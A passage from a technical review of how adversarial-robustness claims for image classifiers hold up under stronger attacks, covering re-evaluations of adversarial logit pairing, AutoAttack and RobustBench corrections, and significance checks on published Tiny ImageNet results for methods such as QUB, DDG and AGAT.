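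Researchers often take a baseline's settings from earlier papers, but those settings can be poor. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from PGD-AT's original value to 0.0005 added 3.47 points under AutoAttack. *AdaGAT* (2025) trained its baselines with the settings in their original papers and reports a gain of 1.36 points under AutoAttack. AdaGAT's gain may well be real, but confirming it would require retraining the baselines with the new method's settings.

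Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, instead used one set of values for their own method on every dataset and network, so they could not tune it separately for Tiny ImageNet. They gave each earlier method the single best configuration from previous work, but a configuration that was best on one dataset may not be best on another. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of trials on held-out training images, including trials of shared settings such as weight decay, and would attack the test images only after the choices were final.

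## Re-evaluations: what stronger attacks did to published claims

Even when researchers tune two methods equally, they usually choose the attacks themselves. Others have since attacked many published models and found robust accuracies from 0.01 to more than 60 percentage points lower than reported.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported a gain of 24 points on ImageNet. Their method, ALP, adds a penalty to adversarial training. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with attacked copies $\tilde x_i$, the loss is

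$$J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\|_2^2,$$

where $J$ is the usual loss on the clean and attacked images, $z$ gives the model's logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES, published a year later, uses a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of logits.

At a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, adversarial training alone had an accuracy of 3.9% and ALP had 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack, none of which took more than 10 steps. All the attacks were targeted, meaning that each tried to make the model predict one particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues preferred these because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed merely by making the model confuse two similar breeds of dog. However, a targeted attack is easier to withstand, so it gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy.

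Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model that the ALP team had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6% under targeted attacks and 0.1% under untargeted ones. The attack needed more steps than it did against an ordinary network, but it reduced the accuracy of both to near zero. Plots of the loss around individual images suggested that it needed more steps because ALP sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, which slows a gradient-based attack.

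The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the re-evaluation's result but said their published figures came from models they had not released. Those figures were for an Inception network. The re-evaluation's code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, describes a 50-layer residual network and 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, the size used in Tiny ImageNet. The re-evaluation is therefore strong evidence against the released model's robustness, but only indirect evidence against the published number.

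### ALP on Tiny ImageNet

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran the test on Tiny ImageNet. They attacked several networks they had trained themselves and an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. The budget was again 16/255. They used 1,000 images, and each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Mosbach is also the outside evaluator who later attacked Hendrycks and colleagues' pre-trained network with 1,000 restarts.

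The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Half adversarial" means that half the training images were attacked and half were clean, the mixture Kannan and colleagues recommended for ALP. Logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that needs less compute, penalises large logits and uses no attacked images in training.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps of 2/255, one run | 400 steps of 4/255, one run | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 restarts |
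|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4 | 12.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| ALP, released model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Half adversarial | 46.3 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 45.2 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
| Fully adversarial | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Fully adversarial with ALP | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

The released model's robust accuracy fell from 31.8% under the short attack to 3.6% under the strongest. The longer attack with larger steps accounts for 21.8 points of that drop and the restarts for the other 6.4. The model led the fully adversarial network without ALP by 6.3 points under the short attack but trailed it by 12.7 points under the strongest.

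The short attack was weak even against adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy fell by about nine points or more between the first attack and the last. The step size is part of the reason. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20 brightness levels, but the box is 32 levels wide at this budget, so a value that starts near one edge can't reach the other.

The two half adversarial networks show how little a gap of about one point means under a weak attack. Under the short attack, ALP led by 1.2 points with random targets but trailed by 1.1 points when Mosbach and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. Under the strongest attack, it led by 4.1 points, or 41 of 1,000 images, with either choice of target. With random targets, the two networks withstood the strongest attack on only 94 and 135 images, so at most 229 images can be discordant, which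 gives a z of at least 2.7 in McNemar's test. The weak attack hid a real difference between the two networks.

Adding ALP to fully adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 0.2 points, or two images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On MNIST, the same addition raised accuracy by 1.4 points under a standard 40-step attack but lowered it by 2.3 points under an attack with 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts. These differences also amount to a few dozen images at most. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may provide some robustness, but much less than its inventors claimed. They could not tell whether the remaining gain was real or whether ALP was still making the attack's search harder.

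They were more certain about logit squeezing, whose accuracy on MNIST fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. An attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, left the same model with 54.1% accuracy. Accuracy that survives a single run of a gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Forty-nine models under AutoAttack

Both re-evaluations of ALP examined a single family of defences. In 2020, Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 models from 35 papers. Most of the papers had appeared at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences, and a few were rejected submissions. Croce and Hein used the original networks where possible, from public sources or from the authors, and otherwise retrained them with the released code. Several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so their defences are not included.

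For 48 of the 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The median drop, calculated from the AutoAttack results, was 3.9 points. The drop exceeded one point for 44 models, 10 points for 13, and 30 points for eight. The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, who had already attacked it with 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than theirs.

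The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for only 21 of the 49 models, while the version with the targeted DLR loss did so for 45.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 16 of the 25 models lost less than six points, and the other nine lost more than 11. Most of the 16 used PGD-AT or a close variant. The table gives examples, in per cent. YOPO is a faster version of PGD-AT, and MMA training adjusts the perturbation budget for each training image.

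| Method | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| YOPO | 87.20 | 47.98 | 44.83 | 3.15 |
| MMA training | 84.36 | 47.18 | 41.44 | 5.74 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 39.97 |

The reported robust accuracies of feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training are 14 and 20 points above PGD-AT's, but both methods are well behind it under AutoAttack. High clean accuracy was a useful warning sign at the time, as all seven models with clean accuracy above 89.9% lost at least 15 points when re-evaluated. It is no longer reliable, because the best CIFAR-10 models now combine more than 93% clean accuracy with high accuracy under AutoAttack, partly thanks to millions of synthetic training images.

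YOPO's reported lead over PGD-AT was 0.94 points, close to the gains in question here, and AutoAttack lowered it only to 0.79. MMA training's reported lead of 0.14 points became a deficit of 2.60 under AutoAttack. Other differences complicate both comparisons. Croce and Hein had to retrain YOPO, so its reported and AutoAttack figures come from different networks, and the MMA model is much smaller than the PGD-AT model.

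Across the 16 models with small drops, the average drop is 3.0 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the original evaluations of two typical adversarially trained models can easily differ by a point or two in how much they overstated accuracy. Some of this spread arises because the papers used different attacks. A paper that attacks its method and its baseline in the same way avoids that problem, so the error in its reported gain should usually be smaller.

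The original figures were less reliable for defences with random components. Croce and Hein report nine results for such defences, and seven fell by more than 10 points. Their full set of attacks reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained ME-Net on CIFAR-10 from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. They tested no models on Tiny ImageNet, so ME-Net's lead there remains untested against these attacks.

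### Corrections to AutoAttack

AutoAttack can overstate robust accuracy too. For each model on its leaderboards, RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any attack it accepts. As of April 2026, the two figures differed for 16 of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255.

Eleven of those 16 are conventional adversarially trained networks, with corrections of 0.01 to 0.13 points. These corrections come from the original evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that targets the wrong classes one at a time.

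The large corrections mostly concern models with unusual components. MeanSparse, for example, adds an operation to a network that someone else has already trained adversarially. Another defence, Stable Neural ODE, adds a block whose output is the solution of a differential equation. The leaderboards also list the original networks, so readers can compare each modified model with its original. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the modified model's lead in points. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

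| Modified model | AutoAttack | Best known | Lead over original, AutoAttack | Lead over original, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 network | 75.28 | 73.10 | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 72.08 | 68.94 | 1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-100 network | 44.78 | 42.25 | 2.11 | −0.41 |
| Stable Neural ODE on CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 4.70 | −2.36 |

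All four modified models lead under AutoAttack but trail under the best known attack. The original CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, from 42.67% to 42.66%, under MALT, an attack published in 2024.

The second row shows a one-point gain that would have passed almost every check described so far. It was measured on 10,000 images with AutoAttack instead of PGD. The modified model is built from the same trained network as its baseline, so seeds, weight decay and checkpoints can't explain the difference. The lead of 101 images is statistically significant if the two models have fewer than about 2,650 discordant images, which is very likely for networks that share their parameters. Yet under the best known attack, the modified model is more than two points less robust than its baseline.

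### Adaptive attacks

The attack that corrected the MeanSparse claim was adaptive, meaning it was designed for one particular defence. A standard attack runs the same procedure on every model. To build an adaptive attack, the attacker works out why the standard procedure fails and changes it accordingly.

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's activations around their average. Suppose an activation averages 3.0 and the operation replaces every value between 2.5 and 3.5 with 3.0. Changing the activation from 3.2 to 3.3 then has no effect on later layers, so the gradient through this operation is zero. A change from 3.2 to 3.6 would affect them, but the attack can't use the gradient to find it.

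The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model to get its output but computes the gradient as if a smoother function replaced the troublesome operation. In the example, treating the operation as if it passed every value through unchanged would restore the missing signal. This gradient is only approximate, but the attacker still tests each altered image on the real model. RobustBench attributes the corrected MeanSparse figures to both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA.

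Other defences need different changes to the evaluation. For Stable Neural ODE, the stronger evaluation added images that Auto-PGD had made against the original network, since many of them also fooled the modified one. For the defence by Xiao and colleagues, it used more random search. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% under 30 restarts of Square Attack together with one run of Auto-PGD.

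Stronger attacks sometimes lower the reported accuracy of an unusual design only slightly. MixedNUTS combines an accurate classifier with a robust one. An adaptive version of AutoAttack, developed in the same paper, lowered its accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100.

An attack can compute the gradient through every layer of an ordinary adversarially trained network, usually with no obvious obstacle to work around, which probably explains why newer attacks change the results for such networks so little. You and Lee's method changes only the loss function, not the network's design, so it is less likely to need an adaptive attack than a method that adds an operation at test time. But ALP also changes only the loss, and short PGD attacks still overstated the robustness of networks trained with it, so a reader can't rule out the problem from the design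 alone.

### The size of the corrections

For conventional adversarially trained models, replacing the original papers' attacks with AutoAttack typically lowered accuracy by about three points, three times the gain at issue. A new method and its baseline share much of that drop, so a one-point lead can remain, as YOPO's did. Where a stronger attack has since corrected an AutoAttack figure, the change was at most 0.13 points. Even if that entire correction applied only to the new method, a one-point lead would shrink to 0.87 points.

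The corrections to AutoAttack's own results were between two and seven points for the modified models and much smaller for the baseline. Correcting an error of that size can turn a one-point gain into a loss.

### Which models get re-examined

Thirteen of Croce and Hein's 49 models lost more than 10 points, but that proportion can't be applied to all robustness papers, because designing an attack takes time and people are more likely to spend it on surprising claims. The ALP paper claimed seven times the accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet and was re-evaluated twice within the year. There was also good reason to test MeanSparse, which had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on both CIFAR leaderboards. Outsiders have much less reason to re-evaluate a paper that reports one extra point on Tiny ImageNet from a slightly different loss.

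Croce and Hein's survey is less selective than the studies of ALP because it covers many papers. But those papers date from 2020 and earlier, when few authors could have run AutoAttack themselves, and some are counted more than once because the survey includes several of their models. The missing models could also make the survey understate how much stronger attacks reduce robust accuracy, if authors with fragile defences were less willing to share them.

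The leaderboards have a similar gap, since RobustBench's corrections depend on outsiders choosing to submit better attacks and adaptive evaluations. Identical figures in the two columns may mean that a stronger attack did not lower the accuracy, or that nobody has tried one. To estimate how often a one-point gain is wrong, researchers would need to draw a random sample of papers that claim such gains, obtain both networks from each, and attack all of them with equal care, which none of these re-evaluations did.

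### No leaderboard for Tiny ImageNet

RobustBench ranks models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. No public leaderboard appears to collect authors' own Tiny ImageNet models and attack them independently. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes Tiny ImageNet, but they trained all the networks themselves and covered mainly fast methods.

Without such a leaderboard, there is no agreed place to post corrections to Tiny ImageNet results. If someone finds a stronger attack, the old figure stays in its paper, and later papers may copy it as a baseline. Readers also lack a shared collection of saved networks on which to count discordant images or try a new attack. The absence of a correction is therefore very weak evidence that a Tiny ImageNet result is right.

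A method's results on a CIFAR leaderboard can partially check its Tiny ImageNet claim. MeanSparse lost its lead on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that the fault lay in the operation and not in one dataset, so a similar Tiny ImageNet claim would deserve the same suspicion. The size of a correction is less likely to carry over. MeanSparse's corrections ranged from 2.18 to 3.14 points, a difference almost as large as a typical Tiny ImageNet gain.

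## Published Tiny ImageNet tables: testing reported gains

Tiny ImageNet has no leaderboard, so readers usually have to judge a method by the tables in its own paper. These tables rarely include everything needed for a significance test, but they often give results for several baselines, attacks and datasets, which together can be better evidence than the headline gain. You and Lee's paper is a useful example because it adds one new loss to nine existing training methods and reports every result, including a bad one.

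### How the new loss works

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the cross-entropy on the attacked image. You and Lee instead lower a quantity that is never smaller than this cross-entropy. Their derivation uses the fact that cross-entropy, as a function of the logits, curves upward but never too steeply. If $f(x)$ and $f(x+\delta)$ are the logits for the clean and the attacked image, the quadratic upper bound (QUB) is

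$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{QUB}}=\mathcal L(f(x))+\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_f\mathcal L(f(x))+\tfrac14\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second estimates how much the attack raises that loss, and the third grows with any change in the logits.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a logit of 2.0 and the wrong class a logit of 0, and an attack lowers the correct logit to 0.5. Cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.47, while QUB is 0.13 + 0.18 + 0.56 = 0.87. If the perturbation had instead raised the correct logit to 3.5, cross-entropy would have fallen to 0.03, but QUB would still be 0.51. QUB therefore penalises even changes that make the model more confident in the right answer. This pushes the network towards logits that respond less to the image, which may partly explain why clean accuracy tends to fall.

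To limit the drop in clean accuracy, You and Lee start training with QUB and shift steadily to the ordinary loss, which has all the weight by the last epoch. They report only this version on Tiny ImageNet because using QUB throughout lowered clean accuracy too much.

### Nine gains and two tests

The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when You and Lee added QUB to each method on Tiny ImageNet. All the methods except PGD-AT are fast methods that avoid multi-step attacks during training. The last column gives the largest number of discordant images at which the AutoAttack gain would be significant under McNemar's test.

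| Baseline | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Discordant images allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-AT | −4.98 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 600 |
| FGSM-RS | −18.67 | −4.09 | −4.66 | (a loss) |
| FGSM-CKPT | −5.82 | 7.84 | 6.12 | any number |
| FGSM-GA | −6.59 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1,464 |
| N-FGSM | −2.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 600 |
| FGSM-PGI | +0.60 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 527 |
| ELLE-A | −1.98 | 4.40 | 3.76 | any number |
| FGSM-UAP | −3.80 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 527 |
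| PGD-AT | −2.15 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 2,300 |

At AutoAttack accuracies near 17%, two unrelated networks would disagree on about 2,900 images. Applying the same two ratios as before suggests an actual number between 800 and 1,150. On that estimate, the gains for FGSM-GA and PGD-AT are significant, while those for N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP are not. Free-AT is less robust, so its two networks probably disagree on fewer images, perhaps 600 to 850, but its gain is still just short of significance.

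Seed variation divides the gains the same way. Using the seed standard deviation of 0.21 points pooled from Wang and colleagues' runs, two single networks must differ by about 0.65 points for the difference to stand out from seed noise. Under AutoAttack, the FGSM-GA and PGD-AT gains exceed this threshold, and the four gains below half a point do not. If the true standard deviation were 0.3 points, the threshold would rise to 0.83 and the FGSM-GA gain would also fall below it.

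FGSM-CKPT has the largest gain because its baseline is weak, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 9.07%. QUB raises it to 15.19%, still more than two points below PGD-AT without QUB.

Both tests rely on figures from other sources. You and Lee do not report per-image results, the number of training runs, any spread between runs, or how many versions of the loss they tried. They chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy "on the validation set", which probably contains the same images they tested on. They claim "significant improvement of robustness" in the abstract of their conference paper, but the paper contains no significance test.

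### Which close pairs change order

FGSM-PGI still leads PGD-AT by 1.63 points under PGD-50-10, but the lead almost disappears under AutoAttack. TRADES leads N-FGSM by 0.76 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.37 points under AutoAttack.

The table in You and Lee includes 12 adversarially trained networks without QUB, and 16 pairs of them lie within one point of each other under PGD-20. AutoAttack reverses the order of four pairs, each of which includes TRADES or GAT. You and Lee group these two methods with a third, NuAT, because none of the three trains with cross-entropy directly on attacked images. The order did not change in any of the nine close pairs where both networks did train that way. The sample is small, and three of the four reversals involve the same TRADES network, but it suggests that PGD ranks two methods more reliably when they use similar losses.

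An experiment by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. Part of the label adjustment in their method, DDG, lowers the target for the strongest wrong class. When they increased this reduction from zero to 1.4 times its normal strength, PGD-10 accuracy rose by 1.88 points, but accuracy under the margin-loss attack fell by 1.00. A change to the training objective can therefore raise a network's accuracy under PGD while lowering its accuracy under another attack.

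QUB also changes the loss, but all eight positive gains in the table remain positive under AutoAttack. Six shrink, by 0.03 to 1.72 points, and two grow.

### Two rows with the same five accuracies

In You and Lee's Tiny ImageNet table, N-FGSM with QUB and ELLE-A with QUB have the same clean accuracy, 41.97%, and the same accuracies under the four attacks, 21.67%, 21.31%, 21.10% and 17.18%. Only the training times differ, at 3.79 and 6.96 hours. The duplicate results appear both in the preprint, which has the conference's format, and in a separate text copy of the paper.

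Two separately trained networks would almost never classify exactly the same number of images correctly on all five measures, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Readers can't tell from the table which row is wrong. The shared figures therefore probably support at most one of the two reported gains, 3.76 points for ELLE-A and 0.48 points for N-FGSM.

Other results in the paper are inconsistent. You and Lee give two sets of CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network at a budget of 8/255 and say the setup was otherwise the same. N-FGSM has an AutoAttack accuracy of 45.17% in one set and 48.98% in the other. PGD-AT with QUB has a clean accuracy of 82.78% in both, which suggests that it is the same network, but its AutoAttack accuracy is 49.02% in one and 49.47% in the other. On CIFAR-100, one network scores 0.37 points higher under PGD-20 than under PGD-10, although the longer attack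 should normally give a lower accuracy.

The accuracy of N-FGSM without QUB differs by 3.81 points between the two sets of CIFAR-10 results, but the gain from adding QUB differs by only 0.28 points (1.43 in one set and 1.71 in the other). Whatever caused the difference in accuracy apparently affected the networks with and without QUB in much the same way.

### Consistency across baselines and datasets

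On Tiny ImageNet, QUB raised AutoAttack accuracy for eight of the nine baselines. If QUB made no difference, each baseline would be equally likely to gain or lose, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. Without the two duplicate rows, the count is six of seven, and that probability rises to 12.5%. The number of gains on Tiny ImageNet alone is therefore weak evidence that QUB helps.

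You and Lee also tested the same nine baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two networks per dataset, and these results add much more evidence. The table gives the AutoAttack gains from the version of QUB that shifts to the ordinary loss.

| Dataset and network | Baselines that gained | Gain for PGD-AT (points) | Change in PGD-AT's clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 8 of 9 | 0.69 | +1.25 |
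| CIFAR-10, wide 34 layers | 8 of 9 | 1.06 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 8 of 9 | 1.18 | −2.03 |
| CIFAR-100, wide 34 layers | 7 of 9 | 1.50 | −5.58 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 18 layers | 8 of 9 | 0.94 | −2.15 |

The five gains for PGD-AT average 1.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Even if the true gain were the same in all five cases, we would expect this much spread from single runs with a seed standard deviation of 0.21 points. A t-test on the five gains gives t = 8.0, far above the 2.78 needed for significance. Together, the five gains are much better evidence that QUB improves PGD-AT than the Tiny ImageNet result is on its own.

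Across all five settings, 39 of the 45 changes are positive. FGSM-RS accounts for five of the six losses, and the sixth is a 4.28-point drop for ELLE-A with the wide network on CIFAR-100. The losses depend on the baseline. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS generates poor training attacks, so QUB smooths the network around uninformative points. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

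They did test whether the gain shrinks as the perturbation budget grows, as they expected because a larger perturbation makes the upper bound looser. For each budget, they trained and attacked new CIFAR-10 networks. These are the AutoAttack gains, in points:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, QUB throughout | 2.06 | 1.72 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| PGD-AT, shifting to the ordinary loss | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
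| N-FGSM, QUB throughout | 2.69 | 2.34 | 1.89 | 0.87 |
| N-FGSM, shifting to the ordinary loss | 1.79 | 1.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All 16 gains are positive, and in every row they shrink as the budget grows, as predicted. But the baselines' accuracy also falls, from 68.03% at the smallest budget to 24.48% at the largest for PGD-AT. As a share of the baseline's accuracy, the gains in the first row are 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.9% and 2.9%, so they don't decline steadily. The table therefore gives stronger support to the claim that QUB helps than to the explanation of why it helps.

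Consistency makes a lucky seed an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out an advantage that QUB had in every comparison. For example, QUB made PGD-AT training 17% longer, and nobody checked whether PGD-AT would have benefited from the extra time. In addition, You and Lee took each baseline's own settings from its original paper, and more careful tuning might have improved some baselines.

### The price in clean accuracy

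For FGSM-GA, QUB gained 75 images under AutoAttack and lost 659 without an attack. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often someone attacks the model. If an attacker alters a share $a$ of the images, and the new method loses $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $r$ points of robust accuracy, overall accuracy improves only if

$$a>\frac{c}{c+r}.$$

The threshold is 6.59/7.34, or 90%, for FGSM-GA and 70% for PGD-AT. FGSM-PGI gained on both measures, so QUB is better there at any share. A user who must assume that every image could be under attack would look only at robust accuracy. But robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is below 20%, so few people could rely on these models in that setting.

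Some papers combine the two accuracies in one score. Wang and colleagues use both the ordinary mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy and the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2CR}{C+R},$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is robust accuracy. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower figure, which is nearly always $R$. The two scores can disagree about the same result. When You and Lee added QUB to PGD-AT, the ordinary mean fell from 30.3 to 29.7, while the harmonic mean rose from 24.8 to 25.4. For FGSM-GA, both scores fell.

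A simpler check is to look for another method in the table that does better on both measures. FGSM-GA with QUB reaches 38.39% clean accuracy and 17.21% AutoAttack accuracy after 19.95 hours of training. Plain PGD-AT reaches 43.15% and 17.44% in 11.29 hours, so there is no reason to choose FGSM-GA with QUB, even though its gain over FGSM-GA is probably real. FGSM-PGI with QUB is more useful because it beats plain PGD-AT on both accuracies and training time, with 43.32% and 18.03% after 7.02 hours, though its lead in clean accuracy is only 17 images.

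### The same baseline in different papers

Clean accuracy also helps explain why results for PGD-AT itself differ between papers. The table compares four PGD-AT results, in per cent, for 18-layer networks on Tiny ImageNet. The last result is from *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026).

| Paper | Clean | PGD, 50 steps or more | AutoAttack |
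|---|---|---|---|
| You and Lee | 43.15 | 21.44 | 17.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | 46.32 | 21.52 | 17.07 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 50.33 | 19.91 | 16.42 |
| Asante and colleagues | 37.18 | 8.81 | not reported |

In the first three rows, AutoAttack accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises. From the first row to the third, clean accuracy rises by 7.18 points and AutoAttack accuracy falls by 1.02. Some of the difference between these baselines may therefore come from a trade-off between the two accuracies, although three laboratories are too few to be sure.

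This ratio gives a rough standard for judging new methods. Adding QUB to FGSM-GA lowered clean accuracy by nearly nine points for each point gained under AutoAttack, which is no better than the ratio between different laboratories' ordinary baselines. Adding it to PGD-AT lowered clean accuracy by only 2.3 points per point gained, so that gain is less likely to be just a move along the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

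Papers disagree even more about fast methods. You and Lee and Zhao and colleagues both trained six of them with 18-layer networks, the same initial learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and the same rule for choosing checkpoints. Here are the two papers' results, in per cent:

| Method | PGD-20, You and Lee | PGD-20, Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack, You and Lee | AutoAttack, Zhao and colleagues |
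|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-AT | 16.04 | 17.47 | 12.03 | 13.67 |
| GAT | 17.30 | 14.51 | 12.62 | 10.82 |
| FGSM-RS | 19.98 | 16.82 | 16.39 | 13.09 |
| FGSM-GA | 20.75 | 16.86 | 16.46 | 12.64 |
| N-FGSM | 20.80 | 16.21 | 16.70 | 12.71 |
| FGSM-PGI | 23.35 | 23.01 | 17.58 | 17.00 |

The two papers' results for FGSM-PGI nearly agree, but those for N-FGSM differ by 4.59 points under PGD-20 and 3.99 under AutoAttack. The order of FGSM-RS and Free-AT under AutoAttack also changes, with FGSM-RS 4.36 points ahead in one paper and 0.58 behind in the other.

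One known difference is the learning rate schedule. You and Lee lowered the rate after 70 of 100 epochs, while Zhao and colleagues waited until epoch 100 of 110, which left much less time for training at lower rates. The schedule can't explain everything, because it hardly affected FGSM-PGI and seems to have had the opposite effect on Free-AT. The networks also have slightly different designs, and each fast method has its own settings.

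These differences can change how good a new method looks. DDG has an AutoAttack accuracy of 16.85%, which is 4.14 points above Zhao and colleagues' N-FGSM baseline but only 0.15 points above You and Lee's. The 4.14-point lead may therefore come much more from a weak baseline than from DDG. The comparison with You and Lee's baseline is not a fair test of DDG, though, because DDG might also improve with their schedule.

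### A PGD-AT baseline of 8.81%

Asante and colleagues aimed to speed up adversarial training by attacking only some of the training images. Their method, AGAT, makes an augmented copy of each image and measures how much the logits change relative to the change in the image. It then attacks the 20% or 30% of images in each batch with the largest relative changes and trains on the others unmodified.

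On Tiny ImageNet, AGAT reached 13.70% accuracy under PGD-50 with 30% of the images attacked, while full PGD-AT reached 8.81%. AGAT's clean accuracy was also higher, at 40.66% compared with 37.18%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviations of the two PGD results were 0.68 and 0.03 points. AGAT's gain of 4.89 points under PGD-50 exceeds the 1.1 points needed for significance by the t-test used earlier.

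Yet AGAT's best result is almost eight points below You and Lee's plain PGD-AT, which faced a stronger attack. The attack and the network can't explain the low baseline. Asante and colleagues used the same network design, budget, step size and number of training attack steps as You and Lee. Testing with 50 steps instead of 20 usually lowers PGD-AT's accuracy by a fraction of a point, not by 12.

Without adversarial training, their networks reached a clean accuracy of only 44.53% on Tiny ImageNet and 83.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.27% and 94.64% in You and Lee. Something in the general training procedure must therefore have lowered their accuracy. The Tiny ImageNet figure also has a standard deviation of 5.01 points across three runs, which suggests that training was unstable or far from finished.

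Short training is the most likely cause. Asante and colleagues do not state the number of epochs, the optimiser, the learning rate or the checkpoint rule, but they analyse CIFAR-10 networks saved at epochs 8, 12 and 16. Full PGD-AT took them 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 hours on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 2.3 and 11.3 hours in You and Lee. Different processors may explain part of that gap. Training without the usual random crops and flips could also lower both accuracies. Reporting the last checkpoint after robust overfitting might explain some of the low PGD result, but not the poor clean accuracy after ordinary training.

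The running times also cast doubt on whether the comparison was equal. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, all of the same size, yet full PGD-AT took 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 36.63 on CIFAR-100. AGAT took about 16 minutes on both. Either PGD-AT trained for more epochs on CIFAR-100 while AGAT did not, or something else slowed the PGD-AT run on CIFAR-100.

The reported standard deviation for PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 is also surprisingly small, at 0.00 around a mean of 14.21%. Three runs would have to agree to within about one image in 10,000. With the seed standard deviation estimated earlier, this would happen less than twice in a thousand attempts, so the three runs may not have been fully independent.

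AGAT is designed for training when time is short, and it may still be a good method for that. With 20% of the images attacked, it halved PGD-AT's training time on Tiny ImageNet and scored 4.09 points higher. But in You and Lee's table, an older fast method, FGSM-PGI, can also halve PGD-AT's training time and reach 23.07% under a stronger attack. To show that AGAT is an advance, Asante and colleagues would need to compare it with FGSM-PGI and with a PGD-AT baseline that reaches the usual accuracy.

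### What four papers report

The table below summarises one Tiny ImageNet claim from each of four papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers are known examples with suitable tables, not the result of a systematic search or a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is. Gains and changes in clean accuracy are in percentage points. The results are for 18-layer networks, at the best checkpoint where the paper gives one.

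| Paper and comparison | PGD gain | AutoAttack gain | Clean | Runs | Spread | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and Lee: QUB over PGD-AT | 1.08 (PGD-20) | 0.94 | −2.15 | not stated | none | best PGD-10 |
| Zhao and colleagues: DDG over TDAT | 0.37 (PGD-10) | 0.21 | +0.93 | not stated | none | best PGD-10 and last |
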